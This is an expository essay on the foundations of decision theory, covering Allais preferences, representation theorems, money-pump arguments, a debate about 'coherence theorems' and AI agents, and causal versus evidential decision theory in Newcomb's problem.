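Suppose the outcome with regret has utility −r. L1 is then better than L2 if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1x − 0.01r. If x is 1.5, r has to be greater than 4, so the regret must be more than four times as bad as winning a million is good. Some people may feel this way. But if you choose L4 and find that you drew ticket 1, you have also missed a million that L3 would have given you. The reply therefore works only if giving up a *certain* million is much worse than missing an uncertain one, or if you don't find out which ticket you drew.

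A bigger worry is that we could excuse any preferences in this way. Gustafsson discusses an example of Broome's in which someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. This person might say that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying at home then counts as two different outcomes, and the cycle disappears. If we could always distinguish outcomes like this, no sequence of choices would violate transitivity.

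To prevent this, Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when reason requires us to be indifferent between them. He allows that cowardice may be worth caring about, but not the mere fact that a different alternative was available. A restriction like this seems necessary, but it means we can't tell whether the Allais preferences violate P2 until we decide whether it is rational to care so much about regret, and the axioms don't determine that.

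### From representation to reality

Even if reason does require all the axioms, an agent may satisfy them without maximising expected utility by his own credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of Jones, who has a glass of aged whisky. Given what he believes and wants, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does so. We may still be able to represent his preferences as those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, and in that case Jones satisfies all the axioms.

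We could exclude such cases with a premise that the philosopher David Christensen calls Representation Accuracy. According to this premise, if a unique pair of functions represents an agent's preferences under the expected utility rule, those functions are the agent's actual credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg object that, like the earlier premises, it has no evidence to support it if it is an empirical claim, and makes the norm trivial if it is a definition.

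We could instead weaken the conclusion to say that a rational agent only acts *as if* maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds nothing to premise 1, since it just means that the agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms. They are right that the theorem then provides no further justification, but it still provides a practical method. Anyone who picks a probability function and a suitable utility function and follows the expected utility rule will satisfy the axioms without checking them one by one.

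Christensen rejects Representation Accuracy and replaces it with a norm he calls Informed Preference. Under this norm, if you are more confident in B than in A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. He then argues that your preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that only one probability function fits both those preferences and Informed Preference. He concludes that your credences ought to match that function.

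Meacham and Weisberg object that, as with Zynda's scale from 1 to 10, the same preferences also fit credences that break the laws of probability. If p is the probability of a proposition, they consider the credence

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2,

which is infinite when p is 1. For probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it gives −1, 0, 2 and 8. These numbers break every law of probability, but they increase with p, so they put propositions in the same order. Someone with these credences could have exactly the same preferences and still satisfy Informed Preference.

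This objection seems right. Informed Preference depends only on which of two propositions you are more confident in, so it can't determine how much more confident you should be. A norm that determined this would have to specify how to weigh differences in confidence against differences in the value of prizes, and that would already be close to the expected utility rule. Christensen's premises support a weaker conclusion, that your confidence ought to obey de Finetti's axioms. But as Meacham and Weisberg say, those axioms are more plausible than the preference axioms we would use to defend them.

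There are other reasons to doubt that we can derive norms for belief this way. Kenny Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), notes that many philosophers think the norms for belief come from the aim of believing what is true, and it is hard to see what inconsistent preferences have to do with that aim. Meacham and Weisberg add that, if the argument worked, it would show that our utilities *ought* to be the same in every state, as the standard theorems assume they are. It would then be irrational to value money more because it is raining and you need a taxi.

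### Other theories have theorems too

Expected utility theory isn't the only decision theory with a representation theorem. Easwaran notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak proved one in 2013 for a theory that permits the Allais preferences. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory evaluates acts in the same way as the rank-dependent theories we met earlier. A cautious agent might weight each chance of something better by the square of its probability. If $5 million has utility 2, then

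L1: 1
L2: 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
L3: 0 + 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
L4: 0 + 0.1² × 2 = 0.02

and the agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. If the weight is just the probability, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Buchak's axioms can't include P2, since the Allais preferences violate it. Someone who thinks P2 is a requirement of reason will therefore reject her premise 1, and someone who thinks the Allais preferences are rational will reject Savage's. A theorem doesn't help us choose between these premises, since both sides have one. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also has representation theorems, as Meacham and Weisberg note, though it is meant to describe how people choose, mistakes included. To justify a rule of rational choice, we have to argue for the axioms.

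### What money pumps add

A money-pump argument for an axiom is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. We have already seen one against cyclical preferences. But someone who knows in advance which swaps are coming can stop early, so Gustafsson uses a different series of offers.

Suppose you prefer the train to the bus, the bus to walking, and walking to the train, and you hold a train ticket. First you can pay £1 to keep the ticket and receive no more offers. If you refuse, you can swap it for a bus ticket. If you refuse that too, you can swap it for walking boots. You know you would accept the boots, since you prefer walking to the train. So the second offer is a choice between the bus and walking, and you would take the bus. The first offer is then a choice between the bus and the train with £1 less. If you prefer the train even at that price, you pay £1 for a ticket you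 could have kept for free.

Gustafsson also uses money pumps against the Allais preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you get L2 or L3. After the toss, you would pay a dollar to swap L2 for L1 or L3 for L4. But before the toss, an even chance of L2 or L3 gives you the same chances as an even chance of L1 or L4: 5 per cent of $5 million, 50 per cent of $1 million and 45 per cent of nothing. You would therefore be paying a dollar for the same chances you started with. If you foresee this, you would pay 50 cents in advance to prevent the swaps, although you could avoid them for free by refusing both.

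You could avoid the loss by planning to refuse the swaps and sticking to your plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he accepts Decision-Tree Separability, which requires you to consider only the options still open. Once you hold L2 and somebody offers you L1, what you planned before the toss no longer matters. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force you to pay and get nothing in return in some possible situation, however unlikely, since whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. With assumptions like these, he defends completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money-pump argument.

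### Are there coherence theorems?

People often confuse representation theorems, which don't involve losing money, with arguments that do. Some writers on AI safety claim that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They infer that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers, because such systems won't follow dominated strategies. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorem exists.

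Thornley reviews the results usually cited. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a representation from axioms, without any premise about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

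Completeness is therefore the weak point. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't change this. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because if you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. If you start with the egg and a dollar, you might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. You would then have lost a dollar, although neither swap went against your preferences.

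Thornley's solution is never to choose an option you like less than one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, you can swap the egg and the dollar for the album, but you must then keep the album. If your strict preferences are transitive and you know which offers are coming, the policy never makes you act against your preferences. It could do so only if every remaining option were worse than one you had turned down, and with foresight you would avoid getting into that position.

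Gustafsson's answer again relies on Decision-Tree Separability. Once you hold the album, the egg with the dollar is out of reach, so having once had it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect your choice. If the two swaps together are irrational, the mistake must therefore be the first one. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences should refuse that swap, and then describes other money pumps in which this caution doesn't prevent a loss. Thornley replies that an AI system could follow the policy, in which case separability would be false of it. As a prediction about AI systems, this seems right, because the policy never makes them choose an option they like less than an available alternative. Someone with Allais preferences, by contrast, would have to keep L2 while preferring L1.

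In a reply to Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions. He also proved that if an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and no series of switches gets it to pay money to end up where it started, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The two agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximising expected utility. Most of their remaining disagreement was over Shah's views that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly and that others had already raised the problem about completeness.

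A later post, *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), proves a result without money pumps. An agent moves between states for a fixed time and cares only about the state it ends in. If it can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is, its behaviour is optimal only if all the final states are equally valuable. But the proof gives every final state a numerical value, which assumes that the agent can compare them all. An agent with a preferential gap between every two states could also stay where it is, and would never end up with something worse by its own preferences. The theorem leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't give the agent probabilities.

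### Starting with probabilities and utilities

Easwaran prefers the naive order we began with, taking the agent's credences and utilities as given and then asking which preferences they make rational.

An old argument for maximising expected utility relies on the law of large numbers. If you make enough independent choices, your total utility will very probably be close to the total expected utility, so maximising expected utility is a good policy in the long run. Easwaran objects that a good series of choices can include bad ones, and that any actual series is finite, so a good total is never certain. We would still have to explain why a high probability of doing well matters more than, for example, avoiding the worst possible result, which is the question we started with.

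His own method begins with a restricted dominance principle, on which we ought to prefer one act to another in some very clear cases. He then adds conditions under which we ought to be indifferent between acts. If we ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, we ought to prefer A to C, so each new condition extends the ranking. At each stage, he checks that the new condition never conflicts with a preference the theory already requires.

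Here is a simple illustration of the method. You are choosing between two acts whose utilities depend on a fair coin:

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 |
| g | 3 | 6 |

Neither act is better in both cases. But suppose you ought to be indifferent to moving utility from one state to another equally likely state. Then f is as good as an act with utility 5 in both cases, and g is as good as one with utility 4.5 in both cases. The act with utility 5 is better however the coin lands, so you ought to prefer f, as the expected utility rule also implies.

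The argument depends mainly on the assumption about moving utility, which a cautious follower of Buchak would reject. Easwaran accepts that people may disagree about such conditions, and thinks his method has the advantage that we can replace one of them without rebuilding the whole theory. He says that, with some natural assumptions, he can derive all the preferences that expected utility theory requires, and more. Suppose you can choose how happy you will be on each day of an eternity in heaven, and one plan is better than another if it is better on all but finitely many days. No real-valued utility function can represent this ranking, but it doesn't seem irrational.

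Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. His approach starts with the agent's actual credences and utilities, so it avoids the gap between representation and reality, but it takes for granted the numbers that Ramsey and Savage tried to explain. It is also only as good as its conditions for indifference, which we have to defend one by one, like the axioms.

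## Does Savage's theorem favour causal decision theory?

If rationality requires all of Savage's axioms, it also seems to require taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which would support CDT against its rivals. This is because Savage's formula, like Lewis's version of CDT, gives each state the same probability whichever act we are evaluating.

### The argument from dominance

Here is Newcomb's problem as one of Savage's tables, with payoffs in dollars:

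| Act | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates taking one, meaning that it yields a better outcome in every state. If we weight the outcomes of both acts by the same state probabilities, the dominant act must have the higher expected utility.

We can also derive this verdict from the axioms without using probabilities. Suppose an act h yields $1,001,000 if the box is full and nothing if it is empty. It differs from taking one box only if the box is full, when it yields more, so by P2 and P3 you must prefer h to taking one box. Taking both boxes differs from h only if the box is empty, when it yields more, so you must prefer taking both boxes to h. By transitivity, you must prefer taking both boxes to taking one. If you regard one of the states as virtually impossible, you may be indifferent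 at the step that depends on it, but the other step still gives a strict preference. The proof doesn't use the predictor's accuracy, so the result is the same whether she is right 99 per cent of the time or always.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out a related argument. You would take both boxes if you knew that the opaque box held a million, and also if you knew that it was empty. You ought to do what you know you would do if you were better informed, so you ought to take both boxes now. Savage's businessman reasoned about the election in the same way.

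### When dominance gives bad advice

The businessman was entitled to his conclusion only because buying a property doesn't affect who wins an election. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* uses an example of Jeffrey's to show what can happen otherwise. A country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and knows that its rival will do the same as it does:

| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
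| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War is worse with nuclear weapons, and so is peace, because of the risk of accidents. Disarming therefore dominates. If w is the country's credence in war, Savage's formula gives an expected utility of −100w for arming and 50 − 100w for disarming, which is 50 higher whatever w is.

But someone who believes in deterrence thinks that war is much less likely if both countries are armed. Suppose the probability of war is 0.1 if the country arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Jeffrey's formula then gives

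arm: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10
disarm: 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

and arming is better. You may disagree about deterrence, but you can't refute it by pointing out that disarming is better in both columns.

A student could use the same reasoning to justify never studying. Suppose passing an exam is worth 20 without studying and 18 with studying, and failing is worth −3 without studying and −5 with studying. Not studying dominates, but by Jeffrey's formula the student should study if it raises the probability of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points. Imagining a better-informed student who already knew the result would not help, because the result depends on whether the student studies.

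Savage requires states to be independent of acts, which excludes both examples. This requirement is a condition on the tables to which we apply his seven axioms, not itself an axiom. The argument for taking both boxes therefore also needs the premise that the contents of the opaque box are independent of your choice, and "independent" can mean different things.

A state S is *evidentially* independent of an act A if learning that you did A wouldn't change your credence in S:

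P(S | A) = P(S).

To define causal independence, write A □→ S for "if I were to do A, S would be true". We read this conditional as holding fixed whatever A doesn't affect, including the past. S is *causally* independent of A if

P(A □→ S) = P(S).

In the exam and disarmament examples, the states are neither causally nor evidentially independent of the acts, so causal and evidential decision theorists agree that we can't use dominance. In Newcomb's problem, the states are causally but not evidentially independent of the acts. FDT uses a third condition, that the states are independent of the output of the agent's decision function.

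### Two tables for one problem

The contents of the box are causally independent of your choice, but they aren't evidentially independent of it, because the predictor is so reliable.

We could instead use the accuracy of the prediction to define the states:

| Act | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates the other in this table. The states are also evidentially independent of the acts. Kment, for example, stipulates that you are 99 per cent confident that the prediction was correct, and that you are equally confident of this given either act. With these probabilities, Savage's formula gives

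one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and you should take one box.

But the states in this table are not causally independent of your choice. Let p again be your credence that the box is full. If you were to take one box, the prediction would be right if and only if the box is full, so P(one box □→ right) = p. Similarly, P(both boxes □→ right) = 1 − p. Your credence that the prediction is right can't equal both of these unless p is one half.

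If we use these causal probabilities in the new table, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p = 1,000,000p + 1,000, as it was in the old one. So CDT recommends both boxes in either table, and EDT recommends one box in either table. Only Savage's formula changes its recommendation:

| Formula | States: full, empty | States: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
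| Savage | both boxes, by 1,000 | one box, by 979,000 |
| EDT | one box, by 979,000 | one box, by 979,000 |
| CDT | both boxes, by 1,000 | both boxes, by 1,000 |

Both tables fit Savage's formalism, since in each an act is a function from states to outcomes. If we divide the states further by the results of coin tosses, an agent can rank all the functions in either table in a way that satisfies P1 to P7. So someone who takes one box needn't violate any axioms. They violate P2, P3 or transitivity only if we describe their choice with the first table.

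We can often settle a conflict between two tables by combining them into a finer one, but not here, because each combined state already fixes what you do. You take one box if the box is full and the prediction is right, or if it is empty and the prediction is wrong, and you take both in the other two states. Savage's framework requires an outcome for every act in every state, so it would require one for taking both boxes in a state where you take only one.

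### Can an axiom require independence?

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that Savage's axioms exclude only some tables whose states depend on the acts, so we still need a separate condition to exclude the rest. P2 is the main axiom that might exclude such tables. If the probabilities of states vary with the act but utilities don't, an agent's preferences generally violate the axioms. But if utilities vary with the act as well, the two variations can cancel out, and the preferences can then satisfy the axioms.

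Take an act that yields $49, $25 or $1 in three different states. Someone who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and values money in proportion to its amount, considers this act exactly as good as $25 for certain. Now consider someone who thinks that performing the act would change the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and for whom the utility of a sum of money, if they perform this act, is its square root. The act's expected utility is then

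12/35 × 7 + 17/35 × 5 + 6/35 × 1 = 5,

which is the square root of 25, so this person also considers the act exactly as good as $25. They believe they can make the best outcome more likely, but the change in utility, which might reflect the effort involved, offsets the advantage.

Baccelli shows that we can construct descriptions like this for any number of acts. So an agent who considers the states independent of the acts can have the same ranking as one who doesn't. We have to add independence to the axioms as an assumption about the agent's beliefs, much like the assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state.

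### States outside your control

Causal theorists can accept all this and reply that the two tables for Newcomb's problem aren't equally good. When introducing tables of this kind, Thoma describes states as conditions that matter to the decision but are outside the agent's control. The contents of the box fit this description, but the accuracy of the prediction doesn't, because if the box is full, you make the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both.

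According to Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, the different versions of CDT share the idea of averaging an act's value across states that the act doesn't causally influence, weighted by the agent's credence in each state. Armendt argues that an agent who uses EDT ignores relevant information. In his version of the smoking case, a gene replaces the lesion. Enjoying a cigarette has utility 2 and getting cancer has utility −1,000. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.74 given smoking and 0.26 given abstaining, so EDT values smoking at about −738 and abstaining at about −260.

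But the agent believes that smoking has no effect on the gene, so the expected utility of each act should include the same term for cancer, −1,000c, where c is the agent's credence that they will get cancer. The acts then differ only in the pleasure, which has probability 0.95 if the agent smokes and 0.05 otherwise, so smoking's expected utility is higher by 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. An agent who abstains gives this up for more favourable evidence about a gene, though abstaining doesn't affect whether they have it.

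The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper put causal beliefs directly into the formula for expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. They evaluate an act by

Σ P(A □→ o) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

Lewis instead puts the causal beliefs into the states. His states are dependency hypotheses, which are complete hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on acts. In Newcomb's problem there are two. Either you would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both, or you would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The two hypotheses are the columns of the first table.

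This approach also explains what was wrong with the table for disarmament. "War" and "peace" don't specify how war depends on the country's choice, but we can replace them with states that do. Here is one way to assign credences that agrees with the earlier figures:

| Act | War either way (0.1) | War only if we disarm (0.7) | Peace either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 |

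Disarming no longer dominates, because arming is better in the middle column. Savage's formula now gives −10 for arming and 0.1 × (−50) + 0.7 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30 for disarming, the same values as Jeffrey's formula. So the causal theorist has a single rule for choosing states that blocks the bad argument for disarming but allows the argument for taking both boxes.

### Gibbard's two conditions

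Gibbard turned this rule into a precise link between CDT and Savage's theorem. Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, asks when a table of acts and states gives the same result as the formula he and Harper had proposed, whose value he calls instrumental expected utility. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, states two conditions that are enough when we add them to Savage's axioms:

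- **Definiteness of outcome.** For every act A, every state S and every proposition X that you care about, you are certain, given S, that X would be true if you did A, or else certain, given S, that X would be false if you did A.
- **Instrumental act independence.** For every act A and every state S, you are certain that S would be true if you did A exactly when S is in fact true.

The second condition is stronger than our definition of causal independence, which only compares two probabilities. Suppose your credence that a lamp will be on at noon is one half, and you can press a switch that would reverse whatever was going to happen. Your credence that the lamp would be on if you pressed the switch is also one half, so the probabilities match even though whether the lamp is on depends on whether you press the switch. Gibbard's condition excludes this case because you are certain that pressing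 the switch would make a difference.

To see how the conditions work, divide the probability that A would lead to outcome o according to which state obtains:

P(A □→ o) = Σ P(s) · P(A □→ o | s), summing over the states s with positive probability.

By definiteness, once we specify a state, there is one outcome that you are certain A would produce. The conditional probability on the right is 1 for that outcome and 0 for every other. By independence, the state would still obtain if you did A, so this outcome is the one in the table where A's row meets the state's column. Substituting into Gibbard and Harper's formula gives

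Σ P(A □→ o) · u(o) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)),

where A(s) is the outcome of A in state s. The right-hand side is Savage's expected utility.

The table with the states "full" and "empty" meets both conditions, but the table with "right" and "wrong" meets neither, assuming you haven't yet made up your mind. Independence fails because if you take both boxes and the prediction is right, it would have been wrong if you had taken one box. Definiteness fails because if you know only that the prediction is right, you can't tell whether you would get a million by taking one box, since the box may be empty.

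Definiteness also excludes some tables that a causal theorist might want to use. Armendt describes a coin that you know is biased two to one, though you don't know whether it favours heads or tails. The two hypotheses about what tossing it would do give heads chances of 2/3 and 1/3, and neither settles how the coin would land. Lewis's theory allows dependency hypotheses of this kind, whereas Gibbard's result requires states that settle the outcome.

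Gibbard's result gives CDT a foundation in Savage's theorem, but only by adding causal beliefs to the axioms. An agent who satisfies P1 to P7 and both conditions ranks acts by instrumental expected utility, whereas one who satisfies only P1 to P7 may be using a table in which the states depend causally on the acts. As Joyce notes, once these conditions are added, the theorem no longer describes expected utility maximisation through constraints on preferences alone.

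Joyce doesn't count this as a fault, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. He objects instead that CDT inherits the problems of Savage's theorem. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent would have to rank a constant act that yields $1,001,000 even when the opaque box is empty. Joyce and Armendt each based their theorems for CDT on other foundations.

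Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive causal beliefs from preferences instead of requiring someone to supply them separately. They start with an agent's ranking of interventions, which set variables in a causal model in the way that Pearl's do(a) sets an act. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, their theorem derives a causal model, a probability function and a utility function such that the agent ranks interventions by expected utility. But an evidential theorist can accept the theorem and still deny that we should choose acts by our ranking of interventions.

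### The evidential theorist's answer

An evidential theorist can copy Gibbard's construction. Replace his conditions with two about evidence. Given any act and any state, you must be certain of the outcome, and every state must be evidentially independent of every act. Then

Σ P(o | A) · u(o) = Σ P(s | A) · u(A(s)) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)).

The first step uses certainty about the outcome and the second uses independence. The left-hand side is the act's news value, so an agent who satisfies P1 to P7 and these two conditions ranks acts as EDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, the table with "right" and "wrong" meets both conditions, but the one with "full" and "empty" does not. If Gibbard's result shows that Savage's theorem supports CDT, then this result shows equally well that the theorem supports EDT.

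The parallel isn't perfect, because an evidential theorist may have trouble finding suitable states. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 per cent of people who take one box but only 90 per cent of those who take both. Your choice is now evidence about whether she is right, so the second table fails the test. The causal theorist can still use "full" and "empty", but the evidential theorist doesn't need independent states, since Jeffrey's formula works for any division into states. Savage's formula is easier for the causal theorist to apply here, but that isn't a reason to think causal independence is the right requirement.

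The evidential theorist does not have to reject dominance between functions either. Suppose a coin decides whether you receive the payoffs in the first or the second row of the "full" and "empty" table, and the predictor has no idea how it will land. The row you get is then no evidence about what is in the box, so an evidential theorist will hope for the second row, as Savage's axioms require. The theorist denies only that *choosing* to take both boxes is just a way of receiving the second row. The choice is also evidence about what is in the box, and a function from states to outcomes does not represent that evidence.

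The causal theorist will answer that such evidence is irrelevant to what you should do, and the smoking case makes this plausible. But this argument is about the purpose of deliberation, and Savage's axioms don't support it, because they are compatible with either kind of independence.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, questions whether causal and evidential independence can differ when we define causal independence with conditionals. She considers an agent who updates by conditionalising on the act once it is performed, and argues from assumptions that classical causal theorists and their critics both accept. She concludes that the agent's credence that a state would result from an act, P(A □→ S), must equal the state's probability given the act, P(S | A). If she is right, a state is causally independent of an act exactly when it is evidentially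 independent of it. This would be a serious problem for Gibbard's conditions. It is less clear that it affects versions of CDT that don't use such conditionals, such as Brian Skyrms's, which Armendt defends.

There are also cases in which dominance seems to give bad advice even though the states are causally independent of the acts. Kment discusses one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the laws of nature and the past together determine everything you do. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, ensures that you won't raise your arm now. You can choose between two bets on P, with payoffs in dollars:

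| Act | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise it | 1 | −10 |

Nothing you do now affects the past or the laws, so P is causally independent of your choice. Raising your arm is better by $9 whether or not P is true. But you are certain that P is true exactly when you don't raise your arm. If you raise it, you will lose a dollar, and if you don't, you will win one.

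Ahmed thinks you should leave your arm down, and Kment agrees, although he doesn't defend EDT in every case. Kment thinks you should evaluate your options as EDT does, assuming that facts outside your causal influence determine your choice, and again as CDT does, assuming that they don't. You should then average the two evaluations, weighting each by your credence in its assumption. A causal theorist could avoid Ahmed's example by holding the laws fixed instead of the past when working out what would happen if you raised your arm, but Kment constructs a similar bet that defeats this version of CDT too.

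If we hold the past fixed in the usual way, Ahmed's table meets both of Gibbard's conditions, so those conditions don't prevent us from applying Savage's formula. Kment concludes that the dominance principle holds only in a restricted form. Someone who accepts it without restriction has to defend raising your arm, even though you are certain you will lose a dollar by doing so.

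## Does the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem favour evidential decision theory?

Jeffrey's formula is exactly the one that EDT uses, whereas Savage's only resembles the causal theorist's. Bolker proved that anyone whose ranking of propositions satisfies his axioms ranks them by news value, and EDT tells us to choose the act with the highest news value. We can apply Jeffrey's formula without finding the right states or mentioning causes. For years, causal theorists had no theorem that they could use as directly.

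### The argument from a missing theorem

The version of CDT that Armendt defends comes from Skyrms, who evaluates an act A by

Σ P(K) · Σ P(C | A & K) · u(A & C & K), summing over the states K and the consequences C.

Each K fully describes the factors that the agent believes are outside their influence and relevant to the outcome. The agent has to find these descriptions before calculating anything. Armendt reports two complaints by Ellery Eells, a defender of EDT. The first is that finding the Ks requires a subtler understanding of causal influence than a useful theory should demand. The second is that Skyrms, unlike Jeffrey, had no representation theorem, and so had no guarantee that his theory applied broadly.

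Joyce was harsher in his 1992 doctoral dissertation. He argued that no account of rational choice is adequate without a representation theorem, because only the axioms show what the account requires of our beliefs and desires. Of the theorems then available, he thought only Bolker's was adequate, so only EDT had a proper foundation. But he didn't conclude that we should accept EDT, because the dissertation also offered a new theorem for both EDT and causal decision theory. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he writes that the causal theory's lack of an adequate theorem "seems to militate strongly in favor of the evidential approach", and then sets out to provide one.

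Joyce has a good reason to want a theorem. "Maximise expected utility" is a demand on a whole system of beliefs and desires, and a theorem divides it into smaller demands that we can examine one at a time. Until somebody does this for CDT, the theory is unfinished, but it can still be true, because whether you should take both boxes doesn't depend on whether anyone has proved a theorem. A proof that no acceptable axioms lead to CDT would have been a more serious problem, but the absence of a theorem doesn't show that there are no such axioms.

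Armendt replies that finding the Ks depends on what the agent believes. If you aren't sure how smoking, genes and cancer are related, you can make each hypothesis about them part of a K. EDT saves you this work by doing without causal notions, but that is an advantage only if we don't need them, and in the smoking case EDT leaves out your belief that smoking is harmless.

### News and choice

Bolker's theorem would not establish EDT even if CDT had no theorem. His axioms apply in the same way to "I take both boxes" and "it rains on Saturday", which are both propositions in his algebra. The axioms constrain how good one proposition can be as news, given how good others are. To reach EDT, we need the further premise that you should choose the act that would be the best news.

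A causal theorist can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and reject this premise. She would be glad to learn that she was going to take only one box, because she would then expect to be rich. She values this news at 990,000 and the news that she will take both boxes at 11,000. She still takes both, because she believes that her choice can't put money in the opaque box. She may be wrong to do so, but she hasn't violated any axioms.

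Jeffrey had an argument for the missing premise. As *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* quotes him, there is no real difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, because "you make the news". This is true of most decisions. If you go to the beach, you bring about most of what would make "I'm going to the beach" good news. But in Newcomb's problem, you make only part of the news. You decide whether to take one box, but the predictor has already determined whether that box is full, and almost all the value of the news comes from that. The two sides disagree about whether the part you don't make should count, so Jeffrey's argument assumes what the evidential theorist has to prove.

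An evidential theorist might instead define "preference" as a disposition to choose, so that the axioms constrain choice directly. But then the axioms no longer favour taking one box. The averaging axiom requires "I take both boxes" to rank somewhere between getting $1,001,000 and getting $1,000, and "I take one box" to rank somewhere between getting $1,000,000 and getting nothing. An agent who ranks taking both boxes higher can meet both conditions.

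Joyce therefore separates two kinds of theory. A theory of "pure rationality" specifies which beliefs and desires a rational agent can hold together, and a theory of choice specifies what to do given those beliefs and desires. He thinks Jeffrey found the correct theory of pure rationality but applied it wrongly to choice. If so, a causal theorist needs a way to apply the same account of value to an act that someone is considering, rather than a rival to Bolker's theorem.

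### Armendt's theorem

We look first at Armendt's attempt, which starts with preferences under a hypothesis. These differ from preferences between conjunctions. For example, you would very much like to have medical insurance under the hypothesis that you are in hospital with a serious illness, but you still wouldn't like to be in hospital with a serious illness under the hypothesis that you have insurance. Both cases involve the same conjunction, "insured and in hospital".

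You can even evaluate an act under the hypothesis that you perform it, or that you don't. Which hypothesis you use usually makes no difference, but Armendt cites a case from Gibbard and Harper in which it does. A man in Damascus knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in the city where Death has predicted he will be, and that Death's predictions are reliable. He can stay or go to Aleppo. Aleppo looks worse to him than Damascus under the hypothesis that he goes, because Death is then probably waiting there, but better under the hypothesis that he stays.

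The same happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose your credence that you will take one box is 0.5, and that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about either choice. Your credence that the opaque box is full is then also 0.5, and taking both boxes has these values:

if you suppose that you take one box: 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000
if you suppose nothing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000
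if you suppose that you take both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

CDT uses the second figure and EDT uses the third. In Armendt's theory, both are values of the same act under different hypotheses.

Armendt takes his mathematics from a theorem that Fishburn published in 1973. The agent has a single ranking of propositions, and of lotteries over propositions, under every hypothesis. If the ranking satisfies eleven axioms, there are a unique probability function P and a utility function U, unique apart from its unit and zero point, such that for incompatible hypotheses B and C

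U(A given B or C) = P(B | B or C) · U(A given B) + P(C | B or C) · U(A given C).

In the example, you are equally likely to take one box or both, so 501,000 is halfway between 991,000 and 11,000.

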